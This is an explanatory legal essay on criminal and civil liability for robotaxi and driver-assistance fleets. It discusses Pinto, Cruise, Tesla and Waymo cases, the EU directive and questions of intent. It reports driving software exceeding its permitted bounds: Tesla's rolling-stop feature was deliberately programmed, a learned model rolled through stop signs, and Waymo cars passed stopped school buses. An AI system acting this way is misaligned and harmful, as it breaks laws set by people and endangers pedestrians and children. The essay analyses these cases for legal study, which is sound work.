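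Ford announced a recall of the Pinto in June 1978 because of the fuel tank, but the Ulrich family did not receive a notice until early 1979. The judge confined the question of recklessness to whether Ford had been too slow to carry out the recall during the 41 days before the crash, according to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017). That put the original design decisions largely outside the charge. The judge also refused to admit several documents the prosecutor considered crucial, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors* reported at the time. Ford argued that if anyone was criminally liable, it was the driver of the van.

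In March 1980 the jury found Ford not guilty on all three counts. Jurors later said they thought Ford had been negligent, but not badly enough for a conviction under Indiana's homicide law. Some of the company's conduct could therefore support civil liability but not a criminal conviction.

If a court took the same approach to a fleet, it would focus on the time between the company's discovery of a fault and the harm. Ford had to reach owners by post and get them to bring in their cars. A robotaxi operator can restrict or park every car the same day, as Waymo did with flooded roads in April 2026. A robotaxi company would therefore find a 41-day delay much harder to excuse, although it could still argue that the risk was small enough to keep driving while engineers worked on a fix.

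### Cruise and the false report

The prosecution most relevant to today's robotaxi fleets concerned what a company told its regulator about a crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

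Cruise employees met NHTSA by video the next morning and summarised the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical trouble kept the crucial part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging. It gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the report, and it omitted the dragging again in another report ten days after the crash. These facts come from the agreement described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024).

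Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. In November 2024 the company admitted the charge and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine and promised a safety compliance programme, annual reports and cooperation with investigators. Prosecutors could proceed with the original charge if Cruise broke the agreement during its term, so the criminal case was still formally open in 2026. They gave Cruise credit for publishing its internal investigation and for ensuring that the employees it held responsible no longer worked there.

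Other consequences were more severe than the criminal fine. California suspended Cruise's licence to run driverless cars, and the company replaced its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune's *GM facing Justice Department investigation* (2024). In a separate California proceeding over the omission, Cruise faced a fine of up to $1.5 million and offered to pay $75,000. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for failing to report the crash fully (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). The agreement let Cruise admit a crime without being convicted of one, which is the kind of settlement Diamantis criticises.

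The charge covered the report, not the driving. It would have been hard to build a criminal case on the car pulling over, since moving out of traffic after a crash is usually sensible and the system had failed to detect the person underneath. The report was much simpler to prosecute because it had a date and a fixed text that investigators could compare with what Cruise employees had already seen on the video.

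In four well-known cases, prosecutors had more success against companies that deceived regulators than against companies whose products or driving killed someone. Volkswagen and Cruise misled regulators and accepted criminal penalties, while Ford and Uber faced questions about dangerous products and deaths and were not convicted. Volkswagen's conspiracy charge, however, covered violations of the Clean Air Act as well as the lies about them. The four cases are also not a representative sample, and, as Diamantis points out, cases that prosecutors decline are hard to find.

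That makes criminal law a useful support for the recall system, which relies on companies to describe their own defects. It is less useful to someone who wants a court to condemn the driving itself. If a company reported each violation accurately but kept its cars on the road, prosecutors would have no false statement to charge. They would have to prove that keeping the cars on the road was reckless, as Indiana's prosecutor tried and failed to do with Ford's slow recall.

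## The fourth view: make the company pay those it injures

The jurors who acquitted Ford in 1980 thought the company had been negligent, which would have been enough to make it liable in a civil court. A claimant there only has to prove that the company's carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. Ford had already lost such a case over the same model in 1978, when a California jury in *Grimshaw v. Ford* awarded a severely burned teenager about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

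On the fourth view, lawsuits like this should be the main legal response to a fleet that drives badly. The company would decide how its cars drive, and would pay for the injuries they cause.

### The case for compensation

Damages rise with the harm, while traffic fines mostly don't. Waymo's school bus tickets in Austin cost $300 each, however close the car came to a child. If a car had permanently disabled a child, the damages could have reached millions of dollars, and the money would have gone to the child.

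The injured person can also start a case without waiting for NHTSA to open an investigation or for a prosecutor to think a jury would convict. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's relatives within two weeks of the Tempe crash (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020, *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*). The prosecutor took almost a year to decide not to charge the company.

The economic argument is that a company that pays for injuries will itself weigh the cost of safety against the cost of injuries, and it knows its software better than any regulator does. Judge Learned Hand put this idea into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

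Suppose a fault injures one person every 50 million miles, and the average award is $5 million. A company whose fleet drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in autumn 2025, would then pay an average of $200,000 a week in damages. A fix costing $1 million would pay for itself in five weeks. If the fleet grew fivefold, the fix would pay for itself in one week.

Some supporters would not require claimants to prove carelessness. The American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety* (2017) proposes strict liability for a driverless future, so that a claimant would need to prove only what happened and that the defendant was responsible. The association represents trial lawyers, who would benefit from easier claims, but the proposal would also spare injured people an expensive argument about software.

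The economic argument fits awkwardly with how real juries behave. Marchant and Bazzi list manufacturers' cost-benefit analyses among the things that make jurors less sympathetic to a company. A company that calculates and records what a precaution would cost may therefore pay more at trial.

### Negligence and the "computer driver"

In a negligence case, the court decides whether one instance of driving fell below the care that a reasonable driver would have taken. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse has automatically breached the duty of care. A sudden brake failure might count as an excuse. In some states, the violation is only evidence of carelessness, or creates a presumption of carelessness that the driver can rebut.

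The claimant must still show that the violation caused an injury, and that the law exists to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm. Both would be easy to show if a car passed a stopped school bus and hit a child getting off. An expired registration would help the same claimant very little, because it has nothing to do with how the car was driving.

Without a human driver, it is less clear whose carelessness counts. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and the engineer Philip Koopman want legislatures to settle this. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a legal category called the "computer driver". If the computer driver's conduct would be negligent in a human driver, the injured person could sue the manufacturer. The manufacturer would keep the usual defences, including the argument that the claimant was partly to blame.

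Widen and Koopman (2024), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, would require the computer driver to match or exceed the care of an attentive and unimpaired person in similar circumstances. This is a higher standard than average driving, because the average driver is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. For cars that can hand control back to a person, their draft statute also specifies a period during the handover when the person cannot be at fault.

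Even when the benchmark is a careful driver, it can matter which one. Waymo compares its software with an imaginary driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the road. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* applies this question to the Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The software may do well if the comparison is about reaction time. Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver, who adjusts to the setting, and so would ask whether the car should have been driving more cautiously past a chaotic school drop-off.

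Shared blame is common in real crashes. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that turned left at night across the path of a speeding car. The other car was in a turn-only lane, so the robotaxi predicted that it would slow down and turn. When the car kept going straight, the robotaxi stopped in front of it. The company said the other driver was more at fault, but a careful driver in the robotaxi's position would probably have waited for the car to pass.

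In such a case, some states reduce the claimant's damages in proportion to the claimant's share of the blame. Others do the same but award nothing once that share reaches about half, and a few award nothing if the claimant was at fault at all.

Negligence law works well for everyday crashes because the evidence can be as simple as a video and the traffic code. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, Koopman (2023) argues that product liability should keep its usual role and not become the only remedy for ordinary road mishaps. Few people with a $5,000 repair bill could afford experts to examine a driving model.

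### Design defects and the record of the fleet

In a product-liability case, the court examines the product rather than one manoeuvre. *Where Tech Meets Tort* (2023) explains that American law recognises three kinds of defect: a unit that departs from its own design, a bad design, and an inadequate warning. When every car runs the software as released, the dispute will usually be about the design. A finding that the design is defective applies in principle to every car with that release.

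Most states use some version of the risk-utility test, in which the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. The claimant normally has to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk. Some states instead consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. That test is easier to explain to a jury, but ordinary people may not know what to expect from a driving model.

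For software, the alternative design may be an earlier release. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had not shown the school bus behaviour before the August 2025 release. If one of the cars had hit a child that October, the child's lawyers could have pointed to the previous version as a design the company had already built and used. Waymo could have replied that the new version was better overall at predicting what other road users would do, and that going back to the old one would have caused different crashes.

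The later fix would be harder to use as evidence. Federal courts generally don't let a claimant prove a defect by showing that the company repaired it afterwards, because allowing this would discourage repairs. But if the company denies that a safer design was feasible, the claimant can use the repair to show that it was.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, thinks a fleet's record can resolve most of these difficulties. Since one operating system drives every car, he treats the fleet as a single driver with far more experience than any person. Under this approach, if a car crashes while the system is working as designed, a court should judge the performance of the whole fleet rather than the circumstances of that crash. If testing before release showed that the cars were at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, the design would be reasonably safe, and the manufacturer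 would not be liable for it.

The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, partly by disclosing the car's annual insurance cost. *Where Tech Meets Tort* describes three federal rules that Geistfeld wants NHTSA to adopt, covering testing before release, software updates after sale, and warnings. Geistfeld wants manufacturers to have a clear target in every state because he believes uncertainty about liability is delaying a technology that will save lives. The article supports the plan but says NHTSA is unlikely to adopt such sweeping rules soon.

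Under this approach, the manufacturer of a safe fleet would still be strictly liable for faulty hardware and for malfunctions caused by programming errors. It could also be liable in negligence if it had designed the car to favour its customers over bystanders. This could apply to a robotaxi company that tuned its cars to save passengers time by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

Koopman and Widen argue that a good average cannot excuse a particular act of careless driving. A person who saves 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They imagine a fleet that halves total deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. It would meet Geistfeld's numerical target, but hardly anyone would call its behaviour around school buses reasonable.

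### One crash under both tests

Koopman and Widen also give an example that shows how much the two approaches differ. An automated car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk while an occupant is asleep in the car. Suppose instead that the car is an empty robotaxi, its vision model misread the signal in low sun, and its fleet has a third as many serious crashes per mile as human drivers.

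If the law recognised a computer driver, the family would have a strong negligence claim. The light was red, the law requiring drivers to stop is meant to protect pedestrians, and an attentive person would have slowed down if the sun had hidden the signal. The company has no excuse comparable to a brake failure. The fleet's good record would not affect liability, and the family's lawyers might never need to examine the vision model.

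Under Geistfeld's approach, the court would first decide whether the system malfunctioned. If a programmer had mistakenly labelled a red signal as green, the company would be strictly liable and the family would win. But if the model was working as designed and had met a situation it handles badly, the court would consider the fleet's record. The fleet is three times as safe as human drivers, which beats the target of twice as safe. If pre-release testing had shown the same result and the company had given the required warning, the family would lose.

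In a state that applies the ordinary risk-utility test, the family would need an expert to propose a better design, such as one that slows the car whenever the software classifies a signal with low confidence. The jury would weigh the lives this might save against its drawbacks, including the risk that other drivers would run into a car that braked unexpectedly. If the family won, anyone else injured by the same release in low sun would have a useful precedent.

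Geistfeld's distinction between a programming error and the limits of a working system is hard to apply to learned behaviour, because nobody wrote the rule that misread the signal. In Waymo's school bus fault, each part of the software may have worked as intended even though the combination broke the law. A family's compensation should not depend on which label a court finds more natural. For a clear traffic violation that injures someone, Widen and Koopman's test is fairer and much cheaper to use.

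A standard based on human ability can also be too low for a machine. Marchant and Bazzi thought that a human driver would probably not have seen Herzberg in time, whereas Uber's laser sensor had detected her early enough for the car to stop. If they were right, Uber might have escaped liability under that standard, but a design-defect claim over the disabled emergency braking might have succeeded. (The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the safety driver's inattention, which suggests that an attentive person could have avoided it.) Claimants therefore need product liability as well, at least when the car could have avoided a crash that no human driver could.

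Marchant and Bazzi expect this greater ability to cost manufacturers money. In almost any crash, a lawyer can argue that the car should have detected and avoided the danger, even if someone else caused it. They conclude that manufacturers could pay more in total even as crashes become rarer. In 2017 a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, collided with a self-driving car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. In their report, the police blamed Nilsson alone, but General Motors still settled his lawsuit.

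### How one judgment can affect the whole fleet

A single award may be too small to change a company's behaviour, but the company's defeat can help other claimants. Under issue preclusion, a party that has fought an issue and lost may be unable to contest it again. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the US Supreme Court allowed claimants in federal court to rely on a finding made against the defendant in an earlier case, even though they had taken no part in that case.

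The issue must be the same in both cases, the first court must have actually decided it, and the first judgment must have depended on that decision. Suppose a jury finds that one release was defective because it misread red lights in low sun. A second person injured by the same fault could ask the court to treat the defect as established. If the court agreed, that person would have to prove only causation and damages.

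The company doesn't get the same benefit from a win, because later claimants haven't had a chance to argue their own cases. It might win nine cases, lose the tenth and be bound by the tenth verdict in all the rest. *Parklane* therefore lets judges refuse preclusion when it would be unfair, for example if earlier verdicts conflict or the first claim was too small to be worth a full defence.

Preclusion fits a fleet well because every car has the same software, but three things limit it. A finding about one release may not cover the next. A verdict that doesn't say which part of the design was defective may not resolve any issue for later cases. A settlement decides no issue, so a company can avoid a damaging finding by paying the claimants with the strongest evidence. Neither the Uber settlement nor the Nilsson settlement established anything about the software.

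A class action goes further by combining many people's claims in one case. Claims over the same software release raise the same question about the defect, but courts rarely certify classes for serious personal injuries because each person's crash, medical history and losses differ. Class actions work better for smaller losses that many people share. Tesla buyers have brought one over the company's promises about self-driving. Even in that case, Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to break up the classes, arguing that nothing proves every buyer saw the disputed statement, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

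### Punitive damages and their limits

Punitive damages let a jury respond to the conduct behind an injury as well as to the injury. A jury might want to punish a fleet company for every time its cars repeated the violation, but the US Constitution limits how far the jury can go.

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned $145 million in punitive damages that a Utah court had approved against an insurer that had refused to settle a claim against its customers. The compensatory damages were $1 million. The Court said few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. Courts can treat repeated misconduct as worse than an isolated incident, but a state generally cannot punish a company for what it did in other states or for conduct unlike the conduct that injured the claimant.

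In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company directly for injuring people who are not parties to the case, but may consider the danger to them when deciding how reprehensible the company's conduct was. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer urged the jurors to think of other smokers in the state.

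The distinction would matter a great deal in a fleet case. If a Waymo injured a child at a school bus in Austin, the jury could hear about the earlier violations there as evidence that the company knew of the danger, but it could not add damages for each of the other children whose buses the cars had passed. The Atlanta incidents might help show what Waymo knew, but a Texas jury could not punish the company for them.

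Several juries could still punish a company for the same release, though some states restrict this. Florida generally bars a second punitive award for the same course of conduct, and Georgia allows only one in product-liability cases. Such rules protect a company from being punished repeatedly for one decision, but they leave later victims with only compensation.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The most important American verdict on driving software so far concerned a car with a human driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). At about 62 mph, it hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon,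 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

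Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber and other business groups argue that the verdict would expand product liability by requiring manufacturers to adopt features not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) says Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment and stresses that the jury put most of the blame on the driver.

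The punitive award is about 4.7 times the $42.6 million in compensation, which is within the single-digit range that *State Farm* described. But courts can still find an award in that range excessive, and state law can be stricter. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million.

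A robotaxi company could not put two-thirds of the blame on an inattentive driver, but a claimant could not accuse it of encouraging a driver to rely too heavily on the software. The verdict may also do little to directly help other Tesla claimants, because Florida has traditionally allowed issue preclusion only between the parties to the first case, and a federal court applying Florida law would normally follow that rule. The verdict's larger effect is probably on settlements, since every manufacturer now knows what a jury might award.

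The case also shows how slow compensation can be. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the appeal will add to the delay. A robotaxi company may issue many software releases in that time.

### The European Union's new directive

European law will make some of these claims easier. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product-liability rules from 1985 but keeps their basic principle of strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Pliauskaite (2024) explains in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* that the directive covers embedded and stand-alone software, including AI systems and software provided as a service.

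The rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. The words "put into service" are useful for robotaxis because an operator may never sell its cars.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer can't escape liability by saying that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was a software update, or a missing safety update, within its control. Without this rule, a company whose fleet drives differently after every release could avoid liability for defects that its updates introduced.

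The directive also helps claimants when the company has the evidence. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, and if the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

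One of the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its legal provisions, says a court should be able to treat a product as defective without separate proof if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Courts will have to decide whether all the cars on one software release count as a series. If they do, European claimants could get much of the benefit of issue preclusion without relying on that doctrine. However, the directive provides only for compensation, so a European court could not use it to award punitive damages.

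### Violations that injure nobody

Almost nobody could have claimed compensation for the school bus violations in Austin, because none of the cars is reported to have hit a child. Negligence and product liability both require an injury or some other recognised loss. Widen and Koopman's proposal has the same limit, because it covers only loss caused by the computer driver's negligence.

There may be narrow exceptions. The student who was still in the road when a Waymo drove past might have a claim in some states for severe emotional distress. District staff spent time reviewing videos and writing to the company, but courts rarely award damages for that kind of loss. A legislature could let people collect a fixed sum for each violation without proving an injury, though it would first have to decide how to count violations.

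In theory, the threat of a future lawsuit should still make a company careful. Suppose one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child, and the average award is $20 million. Each pass then carries an expected cost of $2,000, nearly seven times the price of an Austin ticket. But for the 25 passes that Austin had ticketed by March 2026, the total is $50,000, too little to persuade a large company to take its cars off the road at school hours. Families whose children ride those buses might reasonably want more protection, and they could not sue for it until a car had hit someone.

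## Whether software can show intent or premeditation

A driver who rolls through a stop sign usually decides to in a second or two, for one car at one junction. When Tesla's engineers wrote a rolling stop into their software, they had time to discuss it, set conditions and test the result, and their choice applied to every car that received the release. Many people feel this forethought makes the company's violation worse than the driver's, and some would call it premeditated.

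In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016), the philosopher Patrick Lin imagines a driverless car that has stopped while children cross in front of it. A truck is about to hit it from behind. The car is programmed to get out of the way if it safely can, so it turns right, and the truck drives on into the children. A human driver might do the same in a panic, and Lin thinks we would forgive that more easily than a choice a programmer made a year or more earlier. He suggests that a deliberate choice by the programmer could count as "premeditated homicide", and a failure to think of the possibility as gross negligence.

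A third possibility is more likely than either of these. An engineer may foresee that avoiding a collision will occasionally endanger someone else, but estimate that the chance is tiny and conclude that avoiding collisions saves lives overall, without deciding to kill anyone.

### What premeditation means in law

In American law, premeditation is chiefly an element of first-degree murder, which many states reserve largely for killings that the defendant thought over beforehand, although some courts accept a very short period of reflection. Lin has called premeditation "the difference between manslaughter and murder", according to Stanford CIS's *Should a driverless car kill the kid or the retiree?*, but in most states it separates first-degree murder from second-degree murder. The Model Penal Code doesn't use the concept, so under the Code a purposeful killing is murder however long the killer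 planned it.

A defendant must also have premeditated the killing itself. Someone who plans all week to speed on Saturday and then kills a pedestrian planned the speeding but not the death. A company can likewise plan a traffic violation without planning to hurt anybody. Tesla's rolling stop was therefore premeditated in the everyday sense, but that has little legal effect.

For most tickets, intent does not matter because liability is strict. It matters when a judge or regulator decides how severe a penalty to impose, when the offence requires a guilty mind (as reckless driving does), and when a jury considers punitive damages. Those cases require separating intent to break the rule from intent to cause harm.

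### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla released its rolling-stop feature in October 2020, first to a limited group of early users. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, a car would come to a complete stop unless it met all seven conditions for rolling through. So the software could obey a stop sign, and engineers had specified when it would not.

In October 2021 Tesla added driving profiles called "chill", "average" and "assertive". Drivers could read in the on-screen descriptions of the last two that the car might perform rolling stops, Gizmodo reported. Tesla was fairly open about the feature, unlike Volkswagen with its emissions software. But according to Streetsblog's *Why Tesla Can Program Its Cars to Break Road Safety Laws*, few safety advocates noticed until The Verge published an article on 9 January 2022. "Basically, Tesla is programming its cars to break laws," Philip Koopman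 told Streetsblog.

Tesla had the first of its two meetings with NHTSA the day after the Verge article, and decided on the recall the day after the second meeting. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* describes the recall as "proactively issued", which seems to overstate Tesla's initiative.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). But in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla said it had decided that a safety defect existed. The function had worked as designed, but it could still be a defect because recall law is concerned with unreasonable risk, not with whether the engineers intended the car's behavior.

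No prosecutor is known to have charged Tesla over the feature, and the recall report mentions no fine. This is partly because the duty to stop at a stop sign comes from state law, which NHTSA cannot enforce, as Koopman pointed out. State police can enforce it, but these cars had a human driver who was responsible for supervising the software and whom police could cite. After the recall, InsideEVs reported that one tester said police had ticketed him when his Model 3 failed to stop completely at a stop sign.

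According to Streetsblog, prosecutors have never charged a carmaker for selling a car that can exceed 100 mph. The comparison helps Tesla less than it might seem, because a driver who speeds chooses to do so, while a Tesla driver chose only a profile and the software determined at which junctions the violation occurred.

Even so, a serious charge would have been hard to prove. The seven conditions are strong evidence that Tesla intended its cars to roll past stop signs. But they would also have been the defence's best evidence that Tesla tried to avoid hitting anyone, since they required low speed, good visibility and no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby.

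A year later, on 25 January 2023, NHTSA told Tesla it had concerns about how the software behaved in four road situations and asked for a recall, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). The recall covered 362,758 vehicles, and the problems included failing to come to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023). Tesla had already recalled one version of its software over incomplete stops, so it could hardly claim that the danger was new to it, although the new recall didn't prove that it had restored the old function.

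### Written, tuned, learned and tolerated violations

The Model Penal Code's four states of mind (purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence) fit some origins of a repeated violation better than others.

Engineers who write a violation into the software, as Tesla's did, act with purpose as to the violation. Their state of mind about any resulting injury could be much less culpable. If they considered the danger and reasonably judged it very small, they may not even have been negligent.

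When engineers tune a trade-off, knowledge usually describes their state of mind better than purpose does. Suppose that in training, the software loses one point for each second it blocks traffic and 60 points for crossing a double yellow line. If it predicts a 30-second wait behind a delivery truck, the car will stay where it is. If engineers cut the penalty for crossing to 20 points, the same car will cross. No one has written an instruction to cross the line, but anyone who runs the new version in simulation will see the number of crossings rise.

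Waymo's public position fits this description. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Katherine Bindley of the Wall Street Journal explained that Waymo said it did not intend its cars to bend the rules but had deliberately made them more assertive. Both statements can be true. Under the Code, people act knowingly if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause a result, even if they would have preferred to avoid it.

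This reasoning can go too far when applied to a large fleet. If each rolling stop had a one in 10 million chance of injuring somebody, a fleet that made 50 million of them a year would injure five people a year on average, and the chance of a year with no injuries would be less than 1%. The company would be practically certain that it would injure someone, but so is any large delivery firm with careful human drivers. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, therefore suggests limiting this kind of intent to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular person or a small group. For a fleet, it is usually better to ask whether the risk was justified.

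Learned behaviour is the hardest to classify, and Tesla is again an example. Version 11 of its driving software had more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code, almost none of which remained in version 12, according to InsideEVs' *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*. Version 12 relied on a neural network that learned from examples of human driving. During Musk's demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of human drivers come to a full stop. Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

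Tesla's cars performed rolling stops in one software version because engineers had written a rule for it, and in a later version probably because the software had copied people. Lin would treat these cases differently. In Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives—But Also Take Them*, he says that moral rules programmers write in advance are deliberate decisions made with forethought, and that behaviour a machine learns is not.

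The contrast is overstated for a company that studies its training data. Tesla had measured how rarely people stop at stop signs, so it could expect a car trained to imitate them to roll through unless further training prevented it. That could amount to knowledge of the violation, or at least recklessness about it. Tesla did try to correct the behaviour, which counts in its favour.

Lin's distinction could also give companies a reason to stop writing rules, if courts treated a written rule as premeditated and a learned behavior as innocent. That would be a bad incentive, because a regulator can read a list of seven conditions in a minute and object to any of them, but can't read a neural network in the same way.

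Some learned violations surprise everyone. The fault that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses seems to have been one, at least when Waymo released the software in August 2025. There is no public evidence that anyone at Waymo knew of the fault then, but a court could find negligence if ordinary testing would have revealed it.

### How notice changes the state of mind

A company's state of mind can change while its software stays the same. Suppose it normally receives one report a month of a car misjudging a stop arm, from varied causes such as glare or a dirty sensor. The company can learn little from one report. If ten arrive in a month, chance is a very poor explanation, because independent errors averaging one a month would produce ten or more only about once in nine million months. After the tenth report, the company either knows that something has changed or is avoiding the conclusion.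 If it then leaves the cars on the road unchanged, it is tolerating the violation, even if the violation began innocently.

Notice should come sooner with a fleet than with human drivers because the cars share their software, so even the first report of a violation gives the company a reason to check its logs.

In the school bus case, Waymo's state of mind probably changed several times. A prosecutor would struggle to prove more than negligence for violations in late September 2025, before the company recognised a pattern. After engineers identified the behaviour in October, Waymo knew that cars with the old software were likely to keep passing stopped buses.

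On 30 October, the committee that approved the urgent fix also began analysing how dangerous the behaviour was, according to the recall report on the NHTSA website. A prosecutor could argue that Waymo kept running its cars near school buses before it knew how great the danger was. Waymo could answer that the analysis shows it took the danger seriously. Either way, because it started the analysis, Waymo would find it difficult to argue that it was unaware of any risk.

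Once every car had the fix, Waymo had some reason to believe the problem was over. A court would therefore have to assess what Waymo knew on the date of each violation, and it could find Waymo less culpable for the one on 1 December than for one in early November.

### *Quoine v B2C2* and the programmer's knowledge

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a contract case, but it addresses whose state of mind counts, and at what time, when software acts. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing orders. This left few orders on the exchange, and its software then wrongly calculated that two customers could not cover their loans. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

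That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, for use when the exchange had too few orders. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because B2C2 knew, or should have known, that the buyers were mistaken about the price. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority therefore considered the knowledge of Maxime Boonen, the director who designed almost all of the software. They asked whether Boonen set the fallback price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake.

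The court found that he had not. Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running when it had no market prices, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He hadn't considered how the exchange handled customers' loans. The majority called the price an opportunistic business decision but found no sinister motive. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the trial judge considered only what the programmer knew when writing the software. The appeal judges extended the period to when the contract was made and included the knowledge of whoever was running the program. Otherwise, a trader could discover a mistake, leave the software on to profit from it, and escape the consequences because the code was written before the discovery.

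This extended period suits a fleet. Under the trial judge's approach, the innocence of Waymo's engineers in August would have settled the matter. Under the appeal court's approach, what they learned in October would also count. However, *Quoine* doesn't bind American courts, and it concerned exploiting a mistake in a contract, so it offers a method rather than a rule for traffic offences.

The method also depends on the software being "deterministic", which the court described in two ways: the program always produces the same output from the same input, and it does only what its programmer told it to do. Both were true of B2C2's trading software. A driving model can meet the first description without meeting the second, because a trained network may react identically every time in a way that nobody planned. A court would therefore often find no intention behind the model's individual reactions.

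One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have relied less on the programmer. According to the Singapore Law Review, he would have let a court set aside the contract if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that a fundamental error had occurred. That test works equally well whether a programmer wrote the software's behaviour or the software learned it.

### Judging the company without looking for intent

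Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that present AI systems don't have intentions as humans do, so a law that depends on intention could let the people who use them escape liability. They propose that the law should presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They also propose that where an offence would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the people who design, maintain and use the program should be held to a standard of reasonable care.

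The argument depends on why the law considers people's actual thoughts. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove a person had some awareness that their statements were threatening. Without this protection, people might avoid lawful speech because they fear being prosecuted by mistake. Ayres and Balkin argue that software doesn't need the same protection because it has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They also say that replacing a human agent with an AI one shouldn't lower anyone's duty of care.

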